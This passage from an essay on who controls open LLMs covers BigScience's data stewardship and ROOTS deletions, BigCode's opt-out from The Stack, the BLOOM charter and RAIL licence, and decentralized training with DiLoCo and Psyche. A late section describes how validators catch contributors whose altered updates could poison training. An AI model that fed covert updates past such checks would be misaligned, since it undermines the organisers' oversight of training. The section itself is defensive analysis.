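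A year later, someone who had discussed an illness on air asks to have the conversation deleted. The university decides whether the request is legitimate under local rules, which is one reason the design calls for hosts in many countries. If it agrees, it deletes the transcript, and the laboratory loses the text at its next update. The ban on redistribution is essential because the university could not recall copies from people it had never dealt with.

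The template gives this caller less protection than the design does. It is a contract between the archive and the university, with no procedure for requests from anyone else. The archive must tell the university if it learns that the data breaks privacy law, but otherwise the caller would have to rely on the law. If the archive withdrew altogether, both sides would have to stop using the data within 14 days and then delete it. This would not affect any existing "Derived Work", defined as any artifact created using the data. A trained model would fit that definition, so the laboratory could keep it. The template is also inconsistent, since it calls the archive's permission "irrevocable, perpetual" but lets either side end the contract with 60 days' notice.

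### How much of the plan operated

The Data Stewardship Organization was still not fully established when BLOOM's training began, so BigScience applied parts of the design without it. It asked some providers for explicit permission. Le Scao and colleagues give the examples of the newspaper *Le Monde* and a collection of scientific papers managed by the Allen Institute for AI. These organizations had real influence because they could refuse, while the people whose writing was in OSCAR had none. Laurençon and colleagues say it is next to impossible to identify the individual writers in a web crawl and ask for their consent.

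BigScience also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so it could trace each text and handle it according to its own conditions. It released 223 of the 498 component datasets to people who agreed to follow its ethical charter. Researchers who wanted the rest had to apply. Jernite and colleagues had imagined hosts all over the world, but BigScience kept ROOTS on Hugging Face's platform.

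In early 2023 the project added a public search engine for the whole corpus, so people could look for their own name or work in ROOTS. Each result showed at most 128 words, to prevent anyone from reassembling the restricted texts. Users could flag passages that infringed someone's privacy or copyright, though Piktus and colleagues say the flags were mainly for future research on governance. They describe the system behind ROOTS as a partial implementation of the plan, with a governance structure that "operated only for [the workshop's] duration", so BigScience no longer had a body responsible for responding to flags. Later projects could act on the flags if they used the same hosts and agreements, but Piktus and colleagues report no removals.

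### What deletion can do after training

Deleting a text from a corpus stops future models from learning it from that corpus, but doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) calls removing specific information from trained weights an open technical challenge. The certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without the text, and BLOOM's training run had a budget of more than a million processor-hours.

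Whether a model can still reproduce a deleted text depends partly on how many copies it was trained on. Piktus and colleagues gave BLOOM the beginnings of two Shakespeare quotations. It correctly completed the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet*, which they found in at least 47 places in ROOTS, but failed on a line from *Macbeth* that appeared at least seven times. Two quotations are weak evidence by themselves, but the result fits other research on repetition that they cite. A caller's story that appears once is less likely to be reproduced word for word than a widely copied one.

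An open corpus at least lets people check whether a model is repeating its training data. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) describes attempts to extract training data from StarCoder2, an open model that writes computer code. The researchers chose it partly because they had complete access to its training data, which let them target specific passages. With a closed corpus, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model is repeating their work or has produced something similar by chance.

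Withdrawing a single text protects its author's privacy or respects their wishes, but it hardly changes the model's values, because those come from patterns across huge numbers of documents. To change them, many people would have to withdraw similar material before training.

### BigCode and the right to opt out

BigCode, a successor to BigScience, made withdrawal a routine procedure. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced the project in September 2022, after Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, inspired by BigScience, approached Thomas Wolf. It aimed to build open models that write computer code. By May 2023 it had 675 participants. When they could not agree, a steering committee led by the two companies made the final decision.

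BigCode's dataset, The Stack, contained only public GitHub code whose licence gave others broad permission to reuse it. Hughes and colleagues thought this was not enough, because many programmers had chosen their licences before language models could write code, and a permissive licence did not show that they would have agreed to having their code used to train one. BigCode therefore let programmers opt out, and released a tool called "Am I in The Stack" where they could look up their repositories, the folders in which GitHub stores projects.

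At first, people had to fill in a form and then open a request in a private area of BigCode's GitHub page, as *The Stack* (2022) describes. BigCode later reduced this to two clicks for anyone logged in to GitHub, and its software automatically checked that they owned the repository.

Few people used the opt-out. *SantaCoder* (2023), the report on BigCode's first model, records nine requests before the cut-off, covering 299 repositories. The Stack had already excluded 161 of these because of their licences, so BigCode removed the other 138. By the time it prepared the data for its next model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. Before training StarCoder2, BigCode announced the run on the social network X and gave programmers until 20 November 2023 to respond. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), it then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations. These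 contained 22,066 files, roughly 0.003% of a dataset of about 654 million. A scan for malicious software removed more than twice as many files.

Removing so little code respected the wishes of the people who asked, but it is very unlikely to have changed how the model wrote code. In Hirschman's terms, opting out is a form of exit, and BigCode could easily do without those who left. The first version of the opt-out form asked for reasons, and common answers were that using the code without payment was unfair, that the code contained personal information, and that BigCode should have asked permission first. BigCode kept the opt-out system anyway.

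The low numbers could mean that most programmers did not mind, or that many had never heard of The Stack and so could not opt out. BigCode held interviews and workshops with 50 people, and nobody it interviewed wanted to opt out, although they liked having the choice and being able to see what the dataset contained. But BigCode found these people through the Alan Turing Institute, an Open Data Day event and a Mozilla festival, which tend to attract supporters of open data.

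The procedure also missed some people who did object. Permissive licences allow copying, and *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges that copies in other people's repositories are hard to remove. A contributor to NixOS, a free operating system, complained in a forum post, *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, that only a person with enough authority in the organization could withdraw its repositories. The second version of The Stack drew on Software Heritage, an archive of public code, so BigCode warned that the dataset might include repositories their owners had since removed from GitHub.

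Removals could also come too late. In *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's page, a programmer called arborelia said that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which included the programmer's repositories, although version 2.1 left them out. BigCode had already trained StarCoder2 on the older version. Its terms required everyone who downloaded The Stack to switch to the latest usable version, much as Jernite and colleagues had proposed for modelers. But people had downloaded it 50,200 times by May 2023, and updating a copy does not change a model already trained on the old one.

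BigCode did more than BigScience to protect personal information. It paid 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries, at a cost of $39,000, to mark names, passwords, email addresses and similar details in 12,000 samples of code. It then trained a model to find such details and masked them before training StarCoder. The detector scored 90% on a measure that penalizes both missed items and false alarms, and outperformed the kind of pattern-matching software BigScience had used. Programmers did not have to request this protection, so it also covered those who had never heard of the dataset.

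### The Stack and its copies in 2025 and 2026

*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack and its successor the most influential resource for pretraining models on code. Hugging Face has since released a third version, with code up to August 2025. Its training set contains 15.9 terabytes from 173 million repositories, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models*. Programmers can still look up their code and ask for its removal, a right BigCode introduced for earlier models, and removals take effect in a later release.

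Old copies of The Stack also remain in use. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on StarCoderData, the version of The Stack that BigCode had prepared for StarCoder. That version leaves out only the code of people who had opted out by 9 February 2023, so the model's training data could still include code from a programmer who opted out a month later.

Web text has the same problem, because removing a publisher's pages from Common Crawl today would not remove them from ROOTS or BLOOM. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a list of all the legal opt-out requests that publishers had sent it, in a post it has since marked as obsolete. But the OSCAR text in ROOTS comes from a February 2021 Common Crawl snapshot, and the pages from the websites that volunteers chose come from 2020 and 2021 snapshots.

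## The ethical charter and the licence on BLOOM

BigScience wrote down its values in two documents, an ethical charter for the people building BLOOM and a licence for anyone who used the finished model. Only the charter could influence what BLOOM learned, and only if people acted on it before training began.

### The charter's values

BigScience wrote the charter so that contributors would commit, individually and as a group, to a set of core values. Working groups would also use it as a starting point for documents on particular subjects, such as the licence. BigScience hoped to promote the same values among other researchers too.

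Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the participants settled on five main values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. The charter treats these as intrinsic, meaning valuable for their own sake. It also has extrinsic values, which are means to something else. BigScience defined inclusivity as a sense of belonging as well as the absence of discrimination. Interdisciplinarity is an extrinsic value because working with lawyers and sociologists is one way of being inclusive. Building a multilingual model is likewise a means to diversity. BigScience could later replace an extrinsic value with a better one without giving up the aim behind it.

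The drafters rejected the main Western theories of ethics, such as utilitarianism, because each works towards a single definition of what is valuable. They preferred value pluralism, under which people may put the same values in a different order without any of them counting as less important. They combined this with the Confucian idea of harmony, in which people with conflicting views confront each other and look for a balance. A linguist who cared most about openness and a lawyer who cared most about responsibility could both accept such a charter.

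The charter ranks none of its values above the others, so it gives no way to settle conflicts between them. For example, publishing BLOOM's weights served openness but also let strangers misuse the model, which conflicted with responsibility. The charter's only guidance on misuse is to refer readers to the licence and the model card, which describes the model's intended uses and known faults.

### How BigScience drafted and adopted it

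The drafters began with a shared document where participants could suggest values. They then alternated for several months between live meetings every two weeks and written discussion. Akiki and colleagues recall that debates over definitions became emotional and that getting people involved took a lot of effort. More joined in once there was a first draft to react to. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision, and participants adopted the charter through a questionnaire. Many participants probably first engaged with the charter when it was nearly finished.

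Any member who disagreed with one of the values had the right to object "at appropriate times and places". The charter does not name anyone to hear the objection, and it sets no penalty for ignoring the values. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis describe no case of a member using this right, or of BigScience reversing a decision because it conflicted with the charter. They do mention that working groups disagreed over matters such as the project's timetable. The groups usually talked until they reached consensus, but in a few cases they asked another core organizer to decide.

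BLOOM fell short of the charter in at least one way. The charter sets BigScience the "immediate goal" of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages, but BLOOM's corpus lacks Russian, German and Japanese, which normally appear on such lists.

The charter is undated, so it is hard to say which decisions it could have shaped. It refers to "the future Large Language Model", so it was written before BLOOM's release in July 2022, and the licence of 19 May 2022 cites it. Training had started on 11 March. The drafting probably overlapped with the search for sources in late 2021, so the discussions may have influenced people choosing texts. But the plan for a very large multilingual model predated any draft, and the application for computing time in early 2021 had already listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

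Once training had begun, BigScience could still use the charter to decide how to evaluate the model, whom to give it to and on what terms. It also required anyone who wanted the open parts of the training corpus to accept the charter. These decisions affected how people used BigScience's work but could not change what BLOOM was learning.

### Who wrote the licence

BLOOM's licence is a Responsible AI License, or RAIL. Danish Contractor and colleagues had proposed such licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), arguing that developers and other stakeholders, such as data creators, could use them to set legally enforceable limits based on their own view of responsible use. Contractor then helped write BLOOM's licence with Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face, and others. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, says in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that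 it developed BLOOM's licence jointly with BigScience.

BigScience's legal group had also sought outside help in January 2022, when it held a week-long hackathon with New York University's law school. Thirty legal scholars answered questions from the working groups, including how rights in a text carry over to a model trained on it and which kinds of licence suit a model. They covered nine jurisdictions, including Brazil, China and South Africa, and produced a playbook for people who build language models.

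*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) reports that BigScience first considered banning commercial use. It dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often mattered less to the risk of harm than other aspects of how a model was used. For example, a charity that gives out wrong medical advice for free can hurt people as badly as a company that sells it.

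The list of forbidden uses drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the European Union's draft AI Act. The charter influenced the licence more generally. The free grant reflects its commitment to openness, the restrictions reflect its commitment to responsibility, and two of the clauses reflect its stand against discrimination, but the charter does not mention medicine or asylum, which the licence covers. Participants outside Hugging Face therefore had a say in the licence, though Jernite, Talat and colleagues do not trace any single clause to a volunteer.

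### What the licence allows and forbids

Under the licence, BigScience gives everyone a free, worldwide and permanent right to copy, modify and distribute BLOOM, and a similar right to use any patents the model involves. Users may sell products built on it. BigScience claims no rights in the text users generate but holds them accountable for it. In return, users agree not to use the model in 13 prohibited ways.

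| Concern | Forbidden uses |
|---|---|
| Law | Anything that breaks an applicable law |
| Vulnerable people | Exploiting or harming minors; exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to influence its members in a harmful way |
| Deception | False information meant to harm others; impersonation; text without a clear notice that a machine wrote it |
| Personal attacks | Defamation or harassment; personal information that could be used to harm someone |
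| Discrimination | Discrimination on legally protected grounds; discrimination or harm based on people's social behaviour or personality |
| Legal decisions | Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations; information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum |
| Medicine | Medical advice and the interpretation of medical results |

Some of these bans depend on what the user intends, while others cover a whole field. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that harm can come from a user's intent or from the technology's limits. Even a well-meaning doctor is not allowed to use BLOOM to interpret a blood test, because the model could get it wrong. The draft AI Act treated uses in asylum and law enforcement as high-risk and attached conditions to them, whereas BigScience banned them outright.

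The list does not mention weapons. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven licences of this kind and found that some restrict military uses. Almost all have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

Anyone who shares BLOOM must include the restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the recipient, hand over a copy of the licence and mark any files they changed. They may otherwise choose their own terms. Offering the model through a website counts as sharing it, so a company that keeps the weights on its own servers must still pass on the restrictions.

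The same duty covers every "derivative", which BigScience defined to include fine-tuned copies and other models trained on BLOOM's output to behave like it. The software BigScience wrote to train and run BLOOM is exempt from the use restrictions.

Nothing in BLOOM's weights enforces the charter or the licence. If a user types in a list of symptoms, BLOOM will continue the text, perhaps with something that reads like a diagnosis. The same weights would give the same next-word probabilities under a licence with no restrictions. The licence cannot make the model more cautious or less biased, though it can discourage someone from asking for medical advice.

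BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model, and it asked users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These rights have little effect once people have downloaded the weights, because they can run the model on their own machines without connecting to BigScience.

### A firm that breaks the licence

Suppose a firm fine-tunes BLOOM on old asylum files to predict from an applicant's written statement whether the claim is fraudulent. The firm then sells the model to a contractor that screens applications for an immigration office.

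The firm was free to download and modify BLOOM, but the licence prohibits using the model to produce information for asylum decisions and lists predicting fraud as an example. Fine-tuning counts as use, so the firm has arguably broken the licence before the sale. Having BLOOM label thousands of statements and training a different model to reproduce the labels would not avoid the restriction, because the new model would also be a derivative.

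The firm has to include the restrictions in its sales contract, but they would forbid the client to do what it is paying for. So the firm is more likely to leave them out, and the client may never learn that they exist.

It is unclear who could then take action. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) examines almost identical wording in the general version of the licence that BigScience published later. The firm must make the restrictions enforceable, but Mitchell cannot tell whether it must enforce them, or whether the original developer could sue the firm if it didn't. It is also unclear whether a person harmed by the misuse could sue. A refused asylum seeker might have to show that BigScience and the firm intended the restrictions to give people like them a right to enforce the contract.

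BLOOM's licence is also hard to enforce because it is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", more than a thousand people with no legal entity to act for them. No volunteer is likely to pay for a lawsuit, but Hugging Face might be able to act, since the definition of the licensor also includes anyone who has rights in the model or distributes it.

Mitchell describes a stronger licence that would oblige each developer to enforce the terms against the next user and to report suspected violations to earlier developers. It would also state plainly that people affected by misuse can enforce the restrictions themselves. With those changes, the asylum seeker would have at least a clear basis for a claim.

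### How widely the licence spread

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether the model was really open. The RAIL Initiative responded by introducing the name OpenRAIL for licences that allow free use and redistribution but still restrict users' behaviour. In August 2022 BigScience published a general version, OpenRAIL-M, that developers could attach to any model. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was released under an adaptation of BLOOM's licence, and BigCode wrote a version for StarCoder. The RAIL Initiative also lists a licence that SIL International created for models of indigenous languages, to prevent uses that might harm the communities who speak them.

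McDuff and colleagues counted the licences of models on Hugging Face. In September 2022, 209 models, about 1% of those with a licence, had a RAIL. By January 2024 the number had reached 41,700, or 24%, second only to Apache 2.0. Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion, and text-to-image models were the most common type with a RAIL. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, so the most popular models tended to use other licences.

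The share of models under a RAIL later fell. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) put it at 12.1%, against 61.5% for standard open-source licences. The number under a RAIL still grew to roughly 78,000, because nearly 650,000 models now had a licence. The two studies may not have defined the category in exactly the same way. Some developers have also changed whether they restrict use. DeepSeek placed restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none, while Stable Diffusion's licence changed from a RAIL to an open-source licence and then back to a RAIL.

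BigScience's participants therefore influenced the terms on many models they did not help build. This influence depended on developers being willing to copy a ready-made list. One of the four developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed said licensing was outside their team's expertise. Another had left an existing licence unmodified because users would struggle to tell two versions apart.

Changing the list afterwards was harder. BigScience invited comments in a public thread, yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher who worked on hiding secret messages in ordinary-looking text objected to the rule that users must disclose machine-generated text. The technique could help people evade censorship, but it fails if the text carries a label. BigScience promised to discuss the point, but the rule is still in BLOOM's licence, and the latest edits to BigScience's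 licence files correct spelling and formatting. The RAIL Initiative advises people with a harmless but forbidden use to ask the licensor for an exception. This is simple when the licensor is a company, but much harder for BLOOM because BigScience was a workshop that has since dissolved.

### Whether users pass the restrictions on

Some organizations do share the text of BigScience's licence. Naver Labs, for example, has a copy on its download site. But three studies suggest that restrictions often get lost, especially when people build applications.

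*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compared about 320,000 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face with the models they came from. The licence had changed in 15% of cases, usually to one with fewer restrictions. This figure covers every kind of licence, and many of the original models had no use restrictions to remove.

Restrictions disappear far more often when programmers put a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of popular models with those of the GitHub projects that ran them. Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% broke the model's terms by the paper's rules. Projects kept licences written specifically for machine-learning models, a category that includes RAILs and Meta's Llama licences, in just 0.4% of cases.

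A second study by the same group, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), put the survival rate at 4.2%. It covered only models that declare their training data, which may partly explain the difference. It also found that 314 of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognizable licence had dropped StarCoder's restrictive licence, whose restrictions descend from BLOOM's.

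These studies track projects' licence labels, which are only rough evidence of what people do. A programmer can release an application's own code under the MIT licence as long as they also pass on the model's restrictions, and the label may not show whether they did. Most of the 314 applications may also be harmless. A code-completion tool that omits StarCoder's terms breaks the duty to pass them on, even if nobody puts it to a forbidden use. But people who receive the model this way aren't told about the restrictions, so the restrictions cannot deter them.

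Nobody has good figures on the forbidden uses themselves. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking", although they favour these licences and run a website that generates them. Software can detect that a project contains a certain model but not whether somebody is using it to harass people. They suggest that developers might instead impair a model's performance in forbidden fields, which, unlike a licence, would change the model itself.

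### Neither open source nor enforceable?

Critics say that a licence like BLOOM's is not open source. The free-software movement holds that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. A ban on medical advice violates the first freedom, as McDuff and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper. The drafters answer that "open" in OpenRAIL refers to free access and redistribution, and that they use a separate name to mark the difference. This answers the charge of mislabelling, but people who think software should be free to use for any purpose will still object to the restrictions.

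The legal objection is more serious. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that developers probably have no copyright in a model's weights under American law, because the weights are functional, more like a procedure than a piece of writing. A licence gives permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Without copyright, nobody needs that permission, and the conditions attached to it lose their force.

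A developer could still try to enforce the licence as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright does not protect. In the asylum example, BigScience would have a weak case against the firm and a weaker one against the client, who had never seen the licence.

Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had gone to court to enforce such terms, though some had suspended users' accounts. They cite Stable Diffusion, which people have used to make sexual images of others without consent, despite terms that would prohibit it. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites offering such images, but the model's developers did not. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes an interviewee who said courts had still not rigorously tested RAILs and these licences can create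 a "false sense of security".

The RAIL Initiative replies that enforcement is up to whoever licenses the model, and that the restrictions deter people even without a lawsuit because someone could always sue. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and could be held to account. A hospital or bank with a legal department might well avoid using BLOOM for a forbidden purpose, but an anonymous harasser probably would not. A threat from a licensor with no money or legal form is also not very credible to anyone.

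McDuff and colleagues also defend licences as a stopgap, because AI changes quickly and legislation takes years. A developer can restrict a model on the day it is released and knows its particular weaknesses. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators separate good uses from bad ones, partly because private bans can discourage honest research. The researcher who complained to BigScience about hidden messages is an example. Legislators also answer to voters, whereas the people affected by BLOOM's list had no vote on it unless they had joined the workshop.

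### The licence on INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-1 under Apache 2.0, the licence BigScience had used for its code but rejected for its model. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights for any purpose and lists everything people must do when they redistribute the work, such as keeping the copyright notices. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), this leaves no legal room for a developer to add limits on use. The asylum firm could therefore fine-tune INTELLECT-1 and sell the result without breaking the licence, and only the law would restrict it.

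This is simpler for users and avoids promising protection that nobody may enforce. It also matches how most developers treat models in practice, judging by the applications that Jewitt and colleagues examined. But Prime Intellect made the choice, and someone who had lent it processors and objected to the model's use in asylum cases could not attach a condition to it. Lending hardware to Nous Research's Psyche network does not by itself give anyone a say over the licence either. BigScience's volunteers could at least argue about the terms before their model came out, although the terms they agreed on have proved hard to enforce.

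## What a hardware contributor can change during training

The people and firms that lent processors to INTELLECT-1 affected how much training the model got, but not what text it learned from. Their machines all ran the same program on text from the same mix, and the program averaged the results. As long as the owners didn't change the program, who owned which machine had no effect on the model.

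### One round of INTELLECT-1

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in many rounds between 10 October and 22 November 2024. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) describes how each round worked. The run began with four nodes, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, and later had as many as 14.

A new node first downloaded the current weights from a node that was already training, along with the state of the optimizer, the part of the software that decides how far to adjust each weight. The download took 30 to 60 minutes. Prime Intellect had the other nodes wait because, in trials where they kept training, the new node's first steps caused small jumps in the model's error.

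The node then trained by itself for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes. In each step it processed some text from the corpus and adjusted its copy of the weights. Because the nodes processed different text, their copies gradually diverged.

At the end of the round, each node subtracted its new weights from the weights it had started with to get a difference called a pseudo-gradient. The nodes rounded these numbers to save bandwidth and passed them around a ring until every node had the average. This typically took under two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States and almost eight when they were spread over three continents. Every node then made the same update, so they all began the next round with identical weights.

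DeepMind developed this method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), for training over slow connections. With k nodes, the rule is:

Δᵢ = θ_old − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

θ_new = θ_old − ηΔ

Here θ_old stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, θᵢ for node i's weights after its 100 steps, and η for the size of the update. If η is 1, the new model is the average of the nodes' copies. INTELLECT-1 also used Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

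Prime Intellect had fixed the number of steps, the update rule and the training text, so during training a node's owner could only keep the node running or withdraw it.

### One epoch on Psyche

On the Psyche network, someone with a spare machine can install the Psyche software and become a "client". The network's coordinator is a program on the Solana blockchain. Nous Research divides each training run into epochs of, for example, 500 steps, so that machine owners can join or leave between epochs.

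The coordinator waits until enough clients have connected, and the clients download the current model from Hugging Face or from one another. The coordinator then publishes a random seed, a number that determines which passages each client trains on. Each client fetches its passages, calculates how the weights should change, and sends the other clients a heavily compressed version of the result. In the most compressed setting, it sends only which components should go up and which should go down. Clients share their results after every step, whereas INTELLECT-1's nodes did so after every hundred. Clients also start each step while the previous step's results are still being sent.

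Some clients also serve as witnesses. They confirm that the others are active and have shared their results, and send the coordinator a compact proof. Training continues until the epoch ends, too many clients leave, or too few witnesses report. A few clients then save a copy of the model, and the coordinator waits again for clients to join.

If a client stops responding, the coordinator removes it and the network trains on its passages again. An owner therefore couldn't keep a passage out of the model by switching off a machine, because somebody else's machine would train on it.

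The random seed stops anyone from picking which client reads which passage, but it does not affect which passages are in the corpus. Nous chose those before the run began.

### Who chose the text

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT–1*, the announcement that launched the run, calls the corpus "our curated data mix" and credits Elie Bakouch, who worked at Hugging Face, with helping to compose it. Somebody outside Prime Intellect therefore influenced what the model learned. Hugging Face also lent hardware, but Bakouch contributed knowledge of datasets. The technical report thanks the run's pseudonymous hardware owners only for their computing power.

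The mix changed late in the run. Jaghouar and colleagues give these shares:

| Source | First four fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 55% | 80% |
| FineWeb (general web pages) | 10% | 10% |
| DCLM (general web pages) | 10% | 0% |
| The Stack (computer code) | 20% | 10% |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | 5% | 0% |

Prime Intellect changed the mixture because the model had become much better at predicting code than prose, and the owners' machines simply began to receive the new mixture. As a result, FineWeb-Edu supplied about 60% of the text over the whole run. Its share was largest at the end. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, a small amount of text at that stage of training could still change how a model behaved.

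For Consilience, Nous Research combined 14 trillion tokens from FineWeb (roughly 74%), 4 trillion from the multilingual collection FineWeb-2 (roughly 21%), and 1 trillion of code (roughly 5%). The code collection held only about 0.2 trillion tokens, so Nous planned to use each file about five times. Developers can therefore choose a source's share without matching it to the amount of text available.

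Nous also removed some less common languages from FineWeb-2. It didn't say which languages or why, though it wanted a model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity". Speakers of those languages could have lent Psyche a machine, but the machine would not have trained on any of the text Nous had removed, whereas at BigScience three fluent participants could have added the language.

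### Why the owner makes no difference

A corpus with n sources is a weighted sum,

D = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + … + wₙDₙ,

where each weight w is a source's share and the shares add up to 1. Training on it reduces a weighted sum of errors,

L(θ) = w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ),

where L₁ is the model's average error on the first source, and so on. Raising w₁ makes the software work harder on reducing the first error, at the expense of the others.

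A node's pseudo-gradient depends on the weights it starts from and the passages it happens to draw. The draws vary, but every node draws from the same D, so the expected pseudo-gradient is the same for all of them. Call it m(w), since it depends on the shares. The expected average over k nodes is then

E[Δ] = (1/k) × (m(w) + … + m(w)) = m(w).

The expected average update does not depend on how many nodes there are or who owns them. Adding nodes makes the average less noisy and gets through the corpus faster, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

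With 14 nodes, each contributes 1/14 of the update, or about 7.1%. Suppose an oil company withdraws its node from INTELLECT-1 and an environmental charity supplies an identical one. The charity's node runs the same program on the same data mix, so the expected change in the update is (1/14) × (m(w) − m(w)), which is zero. If 14 nodes had run from start to finish, each would have processed about 71 billion tokens, about 43 billion of them from FineWeb-Edu, regardless of who owned it.

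Had nobody replaced the oil company's node, the remaining 13 would have needed about 8% longer to get through the same trillion tokens.

Suppose Prime Intellect raises Vietnamese from 0% to 5% of the corpus and shrinks everything else in proportion, so that FineWeb-Edu falls from 55% to 52.25% in the main phase. Over a trillion tokens, the model trains on 50 billion tokens of Vietnamese, about 3.6 billion on each of the 14 nodes. None of the nodes' owners has to agree to the change. Portuguese had about a 5% share of BigScience's corpus, so the change could give the model a working knowledge of Vietnamese, which would otherwise be nearly absent from its training data.

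The charity could have had a similar effect if it had been free to choose its own text. With 13 nodes training on the standard mix and one entirely on Vietnamese, Vietnamese would make up about 7.1% of the training text. Even 70% Vietnamese on that one node would bring the total to 5%. These figures are approximate, because averaging the results of separate training isn't quite the same as mixing the text beforehand. But they show that the owner of a fourteenth of the hardware could have real influence over the model, and loses it because somebody else assigns the text.

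### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if every node draws at random from the same mix. If one node had held all the code data, training would have lost that data when the node left. Prime Intellect shuffled its datasets together in advance because some of the files contained long runs of similar material. Whether a node is online must also be unrelated to the text it receives, and owners must run the software as supplied.

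The amount of training is only roughly separate from its content. A model trained on twice as much of the same mix will usually get better at the languages with small shares. Hardware owners as a group can therefore help a language that is already in the corpus, though the organizers set its share.

Hardware owners affected the size of the adjustments made during Covenant-72B's training. Lidin and colleagues had planned to reduce that size steadily, but fewer participants turned up than the plan needed, which forced a change of schedule. The organizers chose to hold the size level for 13,500 steps to reach their target number of tokens, and they kept the training text the same.

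The reasoning applies well beyond DiLoCo. Toth and Oprisa (2026) observe in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* that most existing decentralized methods keep the standard learning problem and change only the systems around it. Their own design also changes the learning problem by giving each section of the model a separate objective. But every section still learns to predict the same target text, so whoever picks that text has the same power as in the other methods.

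In Pluralis-8B, hardware owners had even less access to the training data. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven consecutive stages, and each graphics card held only one. Separate programs called trainers, which need no graphics card, drew passages from the dataset and routed them through the stages. A card in one of the middle stages received only the numbers calculated by the stage before it, so its owner could neither choose the training text nor read it from those numbers.

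### Verification treats disagreement as an attack

A hardware owner could violate the argument's assumptions by running altered software. Projects that admit strangers have to guard against this because a contributor could sabotage the model or collect a reward without doing the work. Their checks compare what a contributor sends with what the assigned work should have produced, and catch any large enough departure, whatever the motive.

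Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, in which a validator scores participants' updates. Lidin and colleagues explain that the validator measures the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying an update. It also compares the model's improvement on the participant's assigned text with its improvement on other text, and gives the participant a negative score if the model improved more on the other text. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates at each step, and the system used updates from 16.9 of them. It also scaled each update relative to the typical size, so that no participant could dominate the average with an unusually large one.

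A participant who thinks the model should know Vietnamese might train on Vietnamese news instead of the assigned English web pages. The update would probably do little to reduce the model's error on the assigned text, so the validator would score it poorly and leave it out. Gauntlet gives the participant no way to explain the choice, and no person considers whether the model should learn Vietnamese.

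LambdaClass, which helps develop the Psyche network, describes a plan for checking contributors' work in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. Selected nodes would repeat another node's training and compare the results. Requiring an exact match would be unfair, because even two chips of the same type can round calculations slightly differently, and the differences build up. The designers therefore have to decide how much variation to accept.

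Verification checks that are too strict reject honest work, while Nous Research warns that checks that are too loose open the training to "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". In 2025 Nous had a theoretical model for verification but said that implementing it in practice was "still an open problem". Its roadmap started with a network that only approved contributors could join, which reduces the need for such checks.

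So a dishonest contributor might have been able to influence a model on Psyche. That would hardly count as having a say in it, because the other participants would not know about the change and could not argue against it. Contributors also can't expect to gain influence as the technology improves, because better verification reduces how much any one of them can change.

LambdaClass says Psyche is built to "distribute control away from a small number of centralized actors". This fairly describes the hardware, since no single data centre has to supply it, but Nous kept control of the corpus for Consilience.

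### A run in which contributors chose the data

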